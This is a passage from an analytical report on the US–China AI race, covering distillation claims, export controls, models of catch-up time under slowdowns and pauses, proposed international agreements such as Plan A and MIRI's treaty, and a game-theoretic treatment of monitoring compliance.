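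Step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable to copy. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes it as the most expensive ability to build and the one where American laboratories lead most clearly. Some American companies therefore hide their models' full reasoning or show customers only a summary.

An experiment in DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 shows how much distillation can help. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters in two ways. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the model solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, it solved 72.6%. But R1 was much larger than the Qwen model, and DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning. A Chinese company using partial answers from an American rival to improve a model close to the frontier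 would probably gain less.

Training on a rival's outputs also doesn't always produce a better model. The outputs can interact unpredictably with the developer's other training data, as Wildeford points out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*.

### What American companies allege and what outsiders can check

Early in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* quotes the accusation. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that OpenAI has also named Chinese organisations, while Google has described similar activity without naming anyone. Fudan University notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information about such attempts through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

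The US government supports the companies. A White House memorandum in April accused Chinese organisations of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". After K3 appeared, the White House said Moonshot had trained it partly on data taken illicitly from American laboratories.

DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' AI. Their denial doesn't cover the later accusations about Claude.

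Outsiders can check only some of the evidence. Anthropic has the account records, so readers have to trust its judgement about who was behind the accounts. McGuire notes that K3 often calls itself Claude and writes in a similar style to Fable, but a model can pick up both habits from Claude's answers on public web pages. Chinese documents are better evidence. Cheung found academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that explain how their authors distil leading models, and the Reuters review that AsiaOne published also drew on recruitment notices and company disclosures. These sources show that the practice is common in China, but not how much it contributed to any leading model.

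### How much of a Chinese model comes from American outputs

Nobody outside the Chinese laboratories has a reliable figure for how much Chinese models owe to American ones, and Gavin Leech's estimate for K3 was rough. To improve on it, a researcher would need Moonshot's training data or would have to retrain K3 without the American outputs and compare the two models. The AI Futures Project infers a share from its estimates of China's lag and catch-up time.

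If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, an invented figure, they would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. But a small amount of data can matter a great deal late in training, when developers teach a model to reason and use tools. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were also tiny compared with the data on which Qwen had already trained.

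Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so Fable 5's outputs could have influenced only the last stage of K3's training. Moonshot must have built most of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model by then, though it could have used outputs from older American models earlier.

Zvi Mowshowitz considers distillation part of the explanation for K3 but "nothing close to the whole story". In *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, he notes that K3's preliminary ECI score is exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, and suggests that K3 may be about as good as its size would predict. This is good evidence against a sudden jump from copying Fable. It is weaker evidence about the effect of distillation in general, because earlier models on the same trend line may also have learned from American outputs.

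Chinese models' progress on the Artificial Analysis index sped up between August and October 2025. The blogger scaling01 considers whether large-scale distillation began then, but regards this as a weak estimate. The same pattern could appear because catching up is easier than leading, because Chinese companies trained for the index's tests, or because the comparison included only the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories.

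Experts disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese developers. CNAS argues that it gives them faster and larger gains than they would make alone, and that other Chinese developers can then distil the improved models without using an American one. Bahrad Sokhansanj wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict models. According to the White House memorandum, distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) disputes this in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1.

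If a Chinese model beats the American model it supposedly learned from at something, its developers must have added their own work. The Chinese techniques that American developers have adopted are further evidence of independent research. But large companies would be unlikely to run thousands of accounts to collect outputs that didn't help them. Distillation most likely provides a useful but minor part of what Chinese models can do, and a larger part of how quickly they match a new American ability.

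### Chips or Chinese policy

Since American export controls began in October 2022, Chinese developers have trained their models with much less computing power than the leading American companies. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released four months earlier, took 6.6 × 10²⁵, nearly 16 times as many, but marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative.

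At Scott Alexander's rate of 12 to 24 months for each tenfold difference, a 16-fold difference would be worth

(12 to 24 months) × log(16) / log(10) ≈ 14 to 29 months.

The measured lag was about half the lower figure, so the difference in computing power is more than enough to explain it. Efficient methods, distillation and published American research probably kept the lag shorter than that difference would predict, though the rate may also be wrong. The difference in computing power reflects money as well as export controls, since American companies can afford more chips.

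Export controls have also failed to keep some banned chips from Chinese developers. The White House said Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. McGuire thinks China is becoming more dependent on American technology, because K3 also needs advanced, mostly American chips to run. According to the Reuters review, distillation could also undercut the controls by letting Chinese developers use American models to improve their own.

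The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres and tighter defences against distillation disrupted methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these measures delayed model rollouts at DeepSeek and Z.AI.

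Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, and The Business Times reports that it expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Moonshot has an interest in making the rule look harmful, but its estimate is the most direct evidence of how much access to chips affects a leading Chinese developer's pace. No Chinese company appears to have said that filing a chatbot with regulators causes a similar delay.

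Chinese experts also point to chips. In China Daily, Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, says that Chinese chips often use different software systems, so developers have to spend time adapting their models. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, lists high-end chips, fundamental AI architecture and the wider technology ecosystem as areas where China must catch up. Neither mentions regulation, though experts are unlikely to criticize it in a state newspaper.

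The pattern of test results is more persuasive evidence that China's chatbot rules are not the main reason its models lag. The rules are mainly about forbidden content, so they should hurt models most on politically sensitive subjects. But CAISI found the largest gaps in hacking, abstract puzzles and rewriting programs, which have little to do with censorship. The rules could still reduce ability in these areas by taking up staff time and money, but that effect should be small for a large company.

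Chinese industrial policy is a more plausible cause. If officials pushed DeepSeek to train R2 on Huawei's chips, as the Financial Times reported, they worsened the shortage by steering the company away from better hardware. But this policy matters so much only because American export controls make the better hardware hard to get.

Two forecasts from late November put the future lag at up to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, expects the American lead to grow from the current three to six months to nine months, as Chinese companies lose smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models at the same time. The headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the same upper figure. If the lag grows that much while China's rules on training stay the same, American restrictions will be the most likely cause. It will be harder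 to tell how much of the growth came from losing the chips and how much from losing the outputs, because Washington and the American laboratories cut off both in the same month.

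## What models predict when only one country slows

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led by four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up. It presents both figures as judgments, without a calculation, and attributes the difference between them to diffusion.

The group uses this estimate to argue that the United States could slow down even without an agreement. Slowing down might even lengthen the lead, if American companies used the time to protect their models from theft. The group also hopes China might follow the American example, and that practice with domestic rules would help in designing international ones. But it concedes that a domestic slowdown can provide at most a year or so of extra time.

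The economist Li Gan turned these judgments into equations in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Most of the paper is about an agreement between two countries to pause, but it begins with one country slowing down alone. The equations can be used to estimate how much time a slowdown in either country would gain.

### Why catching up can take longer than the lag

In Gan's model, the follower advances in two ways. Its own research covers a fixed distance each month, *a*. Diffusion closes a fixed share, *d*, of the gap in capability between the two countries, *G*. Together,

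follower's speed = *a* + *d* × *G*.

Diffusion is strongest when the gap is wide, because the follower has a lot to copy, and it stops when the gap closes.

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is *G*₀. From then on, the gap shrinks at the follower's full speed:

rate of change of *G* = −(*a* + *d* × *G*).

Solving this equation gives the gap *t* months after the halt:

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*d*) × e^(−*d* × *t*) − *a*/*d*.

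The follower catches up when *G*(*t*) reaches zero. If *u* = *d* × *G*₀ / *a*, which is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, this happens after

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *d*.

The lag is simpler to find. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, both countries were moving at the speed *a* + *d* × *G*₀, so the leader had crossed the gap in *G*₀ / (*a* + *d* × *G*₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

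catch-up time / lag = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

Without diffusion, *u* is zero and the ratio is one, so a follower six months behind catches up in six months. The more the follower depends on diffusion, the higher the ratio.

In the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months. That ratio of two requires a *u* of about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies *u* / (1 + *u*), or about 80%, of the follower's progress and closes about 13% of the gap each month. If the gap at the moment of the halt is 100 points, it shrinks as follows.

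| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Follower's speed, points per month | Share of speed from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 | 80% |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 | 70% |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 | 55% |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0% |

The follower covers more than two-thirds of the distance in the first six months and takes another six to cover the rest. By the end it relies entirely on its own research, which proceeds at only a fifth of the follower's original pace.

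### Slowing down without stopping

If the leader keeps moving at a steady speed *v*, the gap changes at the rate *v* − *a* − *d* × *G*. It settles where these terms balance, at

*G* = (*v* − *a*) / *d*.

A leader therefore keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If it moves more slowly, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader reaches its goal first. In the example, the threshold is about a fifth of the leader's normal speed.

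| Leader's speed, compared with normal | Where the gap settles | Catch-up time if the leader then halted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 12 months |
| 50% | 37 | 6.8 months |
| 25% | 6 | 1.6 months |
| 10% | The follower overtakes after about 16 months | None |

If the United States slowed AI development to a quarter of its normal speed, it would stay ahead of China but have little time to react if China sped up or American developers hit a problem. Even if China never overtook it, the slowdown would use up some of the lead time needed for a later halt.

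These calculations treat research speeds as constant. Gan's full version lets them grow. It begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, which has not happened yet, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Forecasters call this stretch the takeoff. The leader's speed is

speed = *φ*(*F*) × √(*x* × *K*),

where *F* is the capability of its best model, *K* is its total computing power and *x* is the share it spends on capability research. The term *φ*(*F*) represents the help that AI gives to researchers, and it grows tenfold during the takeoff. Computing power doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every year. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

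In this version the leader, the United States, normally spends half its computing power on capability research, but it could cut that share to about 0.86% and stay ahead. The threshold is so low because research speed scales with the square root of computing power, so a share 58 times smaller makes research only 7.6 times slower. At 0.85%, the American takeoff would last 47 months, and China would draw level just as the takeoff ended. At 0.5%, with a quarter of computing power going to safety research, China would overtake after about 20 months.

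### How much a halt delays the frontier

A year-long American halt would not delay the end of the takeoff by a year. Companies keep adding chips while they wait, so they do the remaining research faster when they resume. If American developers halt for *L* months at the start of the takeoff and then return to full speed, Gan's equations imply that they finish in month

12 × log₂(2^(*L*/12) + 2^1.5 − 1).

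| Length of the American halt | Month in which American developers finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | None |
| 6 weeks | 18.5 | about 2 weeks |
| 12 months | 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| 36 months | 39.6 | 21.6 months |

During a 12-month US halt, nobody would pass the level at which the Americans stopped. The halt would delay the next step in capability by a full year and AI that outperforms every scientist by about five months.

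If American development halted for 36 months, China would pass the American level after a year and could lead for the other two. But Gan calculates that American developers would still finish the takeoff first, because China would have nobody to copy once it was ahead, and at equal capability its own research would run at only about 13% of the American speed. Whether a two-year Chinese lead would be acceptable depends on what China could do with it.

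The short delays depend on companies buying chips at the same rate during a halt. They might buy fewer, since investors have less reason to pay for chips that developers can't use for research. The halt would then delay the end of the takeoff by more. Gan lists the fixed growth of computing power as one of the model's limits.

### What a Chinese slowdown would change

A Chinese rule that slowed Chinese research would reduce *a*. A small percentage cut in *a* lengthens the catch-up time by that percentage of the lag. With a six-month lag, a 10% cut adds about 0.6 months, or 18 days. An equal cut in diffusion lengthens the catch-up time by that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. That difference is also six months here, so the delay is the same.

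Gan uses the full version to estimate the effect of larger changes.

| Change in China | Catch-up time | Longest American halt that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 13.4 months |
| Own research 25% slower | 13.5 months | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 15.2 months |

Gan uses slower research to represent American hardware restrictions, and weaker diffusion to represent better protection of American algorithms. A Chinese rule that slowed research by the same amount would have the same effect in the equations.

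The rule would have to be severe, though. If research speed depends on the square root of computing power, a rule must cut researchers' computing power by 19% to slow research by 10%, and by 44% to slow it by 25%. China's filing system for chatbots makes no such cut. Of the rules Beijing might plausibly adopt, only a limit on training or on computing power could come close.

Even a severe Chinese rule would not delay the frontier at all if American developers stayed at full speed. Suppose instead that China's own research slowed by a quarter and the United States used all the extra time this allowed, halting for 13.5 months rather than 12. By the formula for halts, American developers would finish the takeoff in month 24.0 instead of month 23.2, a delay of about 24 days.

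The simple version also implies that the lag is a poor measure of how much Chinese rules slow China's own research. If the United States doesn't slow down, a lasting 10% cut in that research would lengthen the lag by only about five days. If the research stopped completely, the lag would grow from 6 months to 7.5 and stay there, because US advances would keep diffusing to China.

That is hard to believe, and it suggests a weakness in the model. In these equations, diffusion requires no resources from the follower, but a real laboratory needs researchers and chips to reproduce a published method or train on another model's answers. A Chinese rule that took staff and computing power away from research would probably weaken diffusion too. If it reduced both research and diffusion by 10%, catch-up time would grow to 13.3 months instead of 12.6. The figures for cuts to China's own research are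 therefore more likely too low than too high.

### Why some American rules raise global risk in the model

Delay is useful to people worried about AI only if it reduces danger, and in Gan's model some American delays do the opposite while China is racing. The danger in question is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Its chance per month is

danger = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*).

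The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of having a model of capability *F* in use, *k*(*F*) × speed is the danger of training a stronger one, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger to about 36% of its previous level. Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn, but it also prolongs the use of each dangerous model.

Gan again follows the AI Futures Project and sets the total so that an American takeoff at full speed, with no foreign rival, carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. China runs at full speed in every case and gains safety knowledge half as fast as the United States does at full speed. For the main results, Gan assumes that the danger from both countries ends when one of them finishes, for instance because its AI can defend against the other's. The last column of the table shows the results without that assumption.

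| American policy, with China racing | Chance of catastrophe | Part that starts in China | Chance if the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month halt, research computing moved to safety | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month halt, all computing power to customers | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
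| Normal capability research, 25% for safety | 57% | 16% | 99% |
| Only older models may help with research | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| Ceiling on the monthly risk | 97% | 47% | 99% |

In a calculation that leaves out China, the risk ceiling lowers the danger from American AI from 75% to 65%, and requiring developers to use older models for research lowers it to 68%. But both rules let American developers move quickly at first and slow them most near the end of the takeoff, where most of the danger lies, which gives China time to catch up. Under the ceiling, China's catch-up time falls to as little as 1.5 months. The world then spends longer with two extremely capable systems, one of them built with much less safety knowledge.

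A limit on the share of computing power for capability research avoids much of this problem because it spreads the delay more evenly. But too strict a limit can increase the risk. When the American share falls from 5% to 0.85%, which is barely enough to keep the lead, the chance of catastrophe rises from 41% to 67%, and nearly all of that risk starts in China. The effect of a halt also depends heavily on what companies do with the time. Of the two 12-month halts, the one that moves computing power into safety research leaves a 29% chance of catastrophe, while the other leaves a 71% chance.

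This ranking conflicts with the AI Futures Project's original preference. In August the group said a risk ceiling was its best guess at the ideal policy, partly because it would slow development late in the takeoff, when time is most valuable. It added that spending more time at lower capability might be better if companies couldn't prevent theft and distillation. By late November the preference had weakened. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rated limits on research computing as similar to or slightly better than rules about older models, and a combination of the two as best. Gan's results show a much larger difference, 41% against 87%, though the 41% also reflects the extra safety research in that policy.

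The last column shows the limits of what an American policy can achieve alone. If China's takeoff remains dangerous after the United States finishes, the year-long halt with safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. The chance falls to 62% if China gains safety knowledge at the normal American rate. A Chinese rule that produced more safety research could therefore greatly reduce global risk without slowing AI development.

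These percentages follow from a chosen 75% starting point and from assumptions about how quickly safety research works, so they are not estimates of the real danger. The more useful finding is that a rule can reduce the danger from American AI but increase the total danger, and this would remain possible with different numbers.

### Assumptions behind the results

The leader's equation has no term for the follower, so the model assumes that Chinese rules do not affect the speed of the American frontier. It therefore cannot be used as evidence for that claim. The model leaves out the possibility that American companies use DeepSeek's techniques in their own models, or that they speed up in response to a Chinese release.

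Suppose a model included an added term that attributed a tenth of American progress to Chinese research, a figure invented for illustration. A rule that cut Chinese research by 10% would then slow American progress by 1%, adding about five days to an 18-month takeoff. The effect would be larger if American developers relied more on Chinese work.

Gan calculates the 80% share for diffusion from the AI Futures Project's lag and catch-up time, so it isn't a measurement either and can't confirm those figures. The share is also sensitive to the lag. With a catch-up time of 12 months, diffusion supplies 94% of China's progress if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight. Assuming a share and solving for the catch-up time gives the following for a six-month lag.

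| Share of China's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 months |
| 25% | 6.9 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 12.1 months |
| 90% | 15.4 months |

The evidence on distillation doesn't show which row is right. It suggests that copying American outputs provides a minor part of what Chinese models can do, but diffusion also includes published research, stolen secrets and the knowledge that something is possible. Diffusion's total share could conceivably be 80%. If the true share were half, a halted United States would have about eight months instead of a year.

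Estimates of computing power suggest a lower share. In Gan's model, American developers do research about 7.6 times as fast as Chinese ones at equal capability and effort, as if China had 1.7% of the American computing power. Parrack's estimate for leading laboratories, based on their chip counts, is only about 1.9 times. If Chinese research ran at about half the American speed, diffusion would explain less of China's progress. Gan reports cases on either side of that figure. China catches up in 7.6 months when its own research runs at 42% of the American speed, and in 6.0 months when it runs at 71% with no diffusion.

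Parrack's comparison does not prove that the AI Futures Project's one-year estimate is wrong. Chinese laboratories may use their chips less efficiently or need more of them to serve customers, so their research could be slower than their chip count suggests. Still, a government that planned a 12-month halt based on that estimate might find that China needed only seven or eight months. It would be safer to measure Chinese progress during the halt and be ready to resume early.

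Gan's model also treats each country as a single developer, so the one-year catch-up time applies only if every leading American company stops. The first real case of restraint at the frontier involved only one of those companies.

### What Anthropic's six-week delay buys

Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

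The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the group's modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, which compares when those capabilities arrive with and without the delay. Lifland thinks it slightly understates the true effect.

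Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop research. Its staff can keep testing ideas and use what they learn in the delayed run, which probably explains why the six-week delay sets research back by much less than six weeks. Amodei's description and Lifland's estimate are compatible, because a company can lose sales when a model reaches customers six weeks late even if its research has hardly slowed.

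Members of the same group have projected the effects of other measures, and these show how much the stage of development matters.

| Measure | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week wait before pretraining | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | about 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
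| 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind | about 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |
| Cap of 15% on computing power for capability research | about a year to the start of rapid self-improvement |

The waiting periods come from Lifland, who assumes they apply to every new model throughout the takeoff. Amodei has proposed the longer one as a law, and Anthropic is trying out the 14-day version. The estimate for the cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which assumes the cap begins in January 2027.

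When a waiting period applies to each new model, the total delay can be longer than a single wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and estimated that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Each wait leaves researchers with a weaker AI assistant, so the next model also arrives later. The delay remains modest because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse. These estimates agree with Lifland's, but they don't independently confirm his because both rely on the same group's model.

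Lifland thinks even the strongest of these measures is too short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead allows without international cooperation.

The estimate of two or three days for Anthropic can't be scaled up to the whole country by multiplying it by the number of American companies. When one company waits, its American rivals can keep advancing, and Chinese developers can still distil those rivals' models. A national rule would hold back all American companies at once, so it would also weaken diffusion to China.

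The difference between delaying a training run and slowing research still applies to China. If Beijing made every Chinese developer wait six weeks before one large training run but let research continue, Chinese capabilities would probably arrive much less than six weeks late. On Lifland's figures, the delay might be a few days, and the United States could halt for about that much longer without losing its lead. To give the United States months, a Chinese rule would have to keep restricting the computing power that developers use for research.

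## What joint restraint could add, and how long it could last

A country can slow down alone only until its rival catches up. The AI Futures Project thinks this gives the United States about a year, while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates around six months. If both countries slow down together, neither gains on the other, so this limit doesn't apply. An agreement might therefore provide enough time if making advanced AI safe takes ten years, which American policy alone can't do.

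In the invented example from the start of this report, an American delay alone can't move the first arrival past month 31, whether it lasts one year or ten. If both countries delay by ten years, the first arrival moves to month 144.

Other countries could still shorten the delay. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. A longer delay would therefore require an agreement that covers everyone able to build the same systems. Scher and colleagues think the two countries could bring in most others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and could sanction those that refused.

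### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed plan for joint restraint, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026, and describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The plan is a year-by-year story with supplements on how each part would work. In the story, superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all mental work) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Lawfare calls the method "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might work. This can expose a missing step, but it can't show how likely governments are to take the steps.

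In *Plan A*, which Scott Alexander helped write, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid an AI race. His *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how they could enforce the deal without trusting each other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which is possible because only a few companies design or make them. They would find existing chips by checking customer records and looking for large data centres, which use too much electricity to hide easily. *Plan A* estimates that this would locate 98.5% of the chips. Both countries would then move those chips to licensed data centres, where each could inspect the other's work. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take a year or two to develop.

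AI development continues after the agreement. In the early 2030s the two governments together raise a shared ceiling on capability. They pause development around 2035, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. They keep these systems in secured data centres and use them to work out how to make stronger AI safe. Development restarts in 2040.

Alexander gives three main reasons not to wait much longer:

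- The agreement could collapse. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- A secret project could use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors had missed. The plan's authors calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, inspectors can no longer find every place where someone might do it.

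A collapse could leave the world worse off than if the countries had never paused. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a new race would be much faster and more dangerous. Someone who thinks the original race would almost certainly end in disaster has little to lose by risking a collapse. But if the original race would have been fairly slow and safe, a pause that later collapsed could do great harm. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would deter either country from racing by threatening its AI chips.

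Gan's equations show how large this effect could be. At full speed, American developers need 18 months to complete the takeoff. If they pause for 36 months at the start and keep adding chips, they then need only 3.6 months. After a five-year pause, they need about one month.

### The treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, wants a stricter agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the belief that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. Plan A rests on the belief that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). MIRI's treaty would halt progress before AI reached human level across all mental work, possibly for decades.

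The United States and China would lead a coalition and govern it through an executive council. Its rules for training would depend on how many calculations a developer uses.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for extra duties. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, which would have been more than three times the limit.

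A limit on the calculations used in training weakens as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given capability each year, a rate invented for illustration, after five years a training run just below the limit would produce a model as capable as one trained with 3.2 × 10²⁵ calculations today. That is about half Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. MIRI's treaty would therefore also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors' methods would include interviewing researchers and relying on whistleblowers.

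Plan A instead makes research open. Openness reduces the reward for secret discoveries, but a hidden project could also use whatever others published. MIRI's ban would deny a hidden project those ideas, although a few people working on an algorithm would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a data centre.

Scher and colleagues say their treaty would work technically if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. They also accept that it would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, imposing costs on industry and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) question whether states would accept enough monitoring to verify a moratorium. They also expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available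 hardware.

### Why each country would race without monitoring

Gan uses a game to ask whether two rivals would keep an agreement voluntarily. Each country either pauses or secretly advances. A country's payoff is

(chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (value of survival + value of its share of control) − cost.

In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 and full control over the outcome is worth 4. The countries split control equally if both advance or both pause, and a country that advances alone gets all of it. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Gan chose these numbers for illustration, and no evidence supports the values of survival and control.

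| This country | Its rival | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Advances | Pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Advances | Advances | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances | 0.8 × (1 + 0) − 0.2 | 0.6 |

If its rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, the country gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Each country therefore advances whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5 if both paused.

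Monitoring can change this. Suppose inspectors would detect a secret project at an average rate of *m* times per month, and the other country has *w* months to respond before the cheat overtakes it. The chance of catching the cheat in time is

1 − e^(−*m* × *w*).

If inspectors catch the cheating country in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. An agreement must then meet two conditions.

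To deter cheating, its expected payoff must be no higher than that of complying. With these payoffs, the chance of catching a cheat must be at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. If the response window is 12 months, the detection rate *m* must be at least 0.032 per month.

Each country will consent only if monitoring costs it no more than it gains from the agreement. The gain is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 and the cost is 27 × *m*, so *m* can be at most about 0.056.

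Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.9 months. With a shorter window, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating outweighs the agreement's benefits.

At the minimum level of monitoring that meets the deterrence condition, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10% with a 12-month window, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Governments that want protection against a reckless rival would need much cheaper inspections than the game assumes. Even with good monitoring, both countries might race if each expected the other to.

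### Why the agreement weakens with time

During a joint pause, the American lead in capability stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. A secret Chinese programme that starts later in the pause has more computing power, so it needs less time to reach the American level. The table gives Gan's figures for an agreement planned to last 36 months, again assuming that computing power doubles every six months.

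| Months since the pause began | China's catch-up time | Minimum monitoring cost | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. They would stop cooperating after month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. Cooperation can end this way even if both countries comply perfectly and nothing goes wrong politically.

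The date depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do equal safety research | 25.5 |

If both countries do equal safety research, the pause is safer and therefore more valuable to both. Each then has more to lose by cheating and can afford to spend more on monitoring.

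The result also depends on the assumed risks. In Gan's larger model of the takeoff, an unrestrained race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, twice the figure in the game. At that level, the United States would rather keep waiting than restart after catching China cheating, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

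These dates don't apply directly to Plan A. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, while Plan A's begins at roughly the point where Gan's takeoff ends. The two also differ in how much computing power a cheat could use. Gan's secret programme runs at its normal speed, but under Plan A nearly all Chinese chips would be in data centres that American inspectors could audit.

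Suppose a secret programme had only 1.5% of China's chips. If research speed depends on the square root of computing power, its own research would run at about 12% of the normal speed. Under the simple catch-up equations, it would need about 26 months, instead of 12, to catch up with a leader that had halted. If inspectors also accounted for every new chip, the programme's computing power couldn't grow, and the time available to respond would shrink only as algorithms improved. Tracking chips could therefore do more to make an agreement last than inspecting known data centres more often.

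### How Chinese policy changes the terms

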